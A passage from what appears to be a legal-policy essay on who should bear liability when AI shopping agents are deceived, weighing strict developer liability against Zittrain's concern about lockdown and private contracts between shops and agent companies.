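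A good rule would put much of the cost of a loss on whoever can most cheaply prevent the next one. For a weakness in the agent, that is usually the developer, who can correct it for all users at once and see patterns that no single user can. But if developers had to pay every time an agent was deceived, their cheapest precaution might be to confine agents to a few large sites. Strict liability could therefore cause the lockdown that Zittrain feared, even without panic among users.

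Zittrain proposed that a company that decides what its customers' machines may run should bear more responsibility for the results than one that leaves them open. If the same rule applied to agents, a developer that sold a closed service with approved sources would be responsible when one of those sources robbed a customer. A developer that let its agent read the whole web would not be responsible for every page, but it could still be liable for leaving out basic protections such as a spending limit or a clear confirmation before payment. Most users, however, would not know which kind of agent they had chosen until something went wrong.

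Shops and agent companies may settle some of these matters by contract before the courts do. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, notes it is still unclear whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents and how payment will work. An agreement that let agents into a shop in exchange for identification, a fee and a promise to refund deceived customers could serve users well. But the largest companies could negotiate one most easily, and a new agent or a small shop might have to accept terms its bigger rivals wrote.
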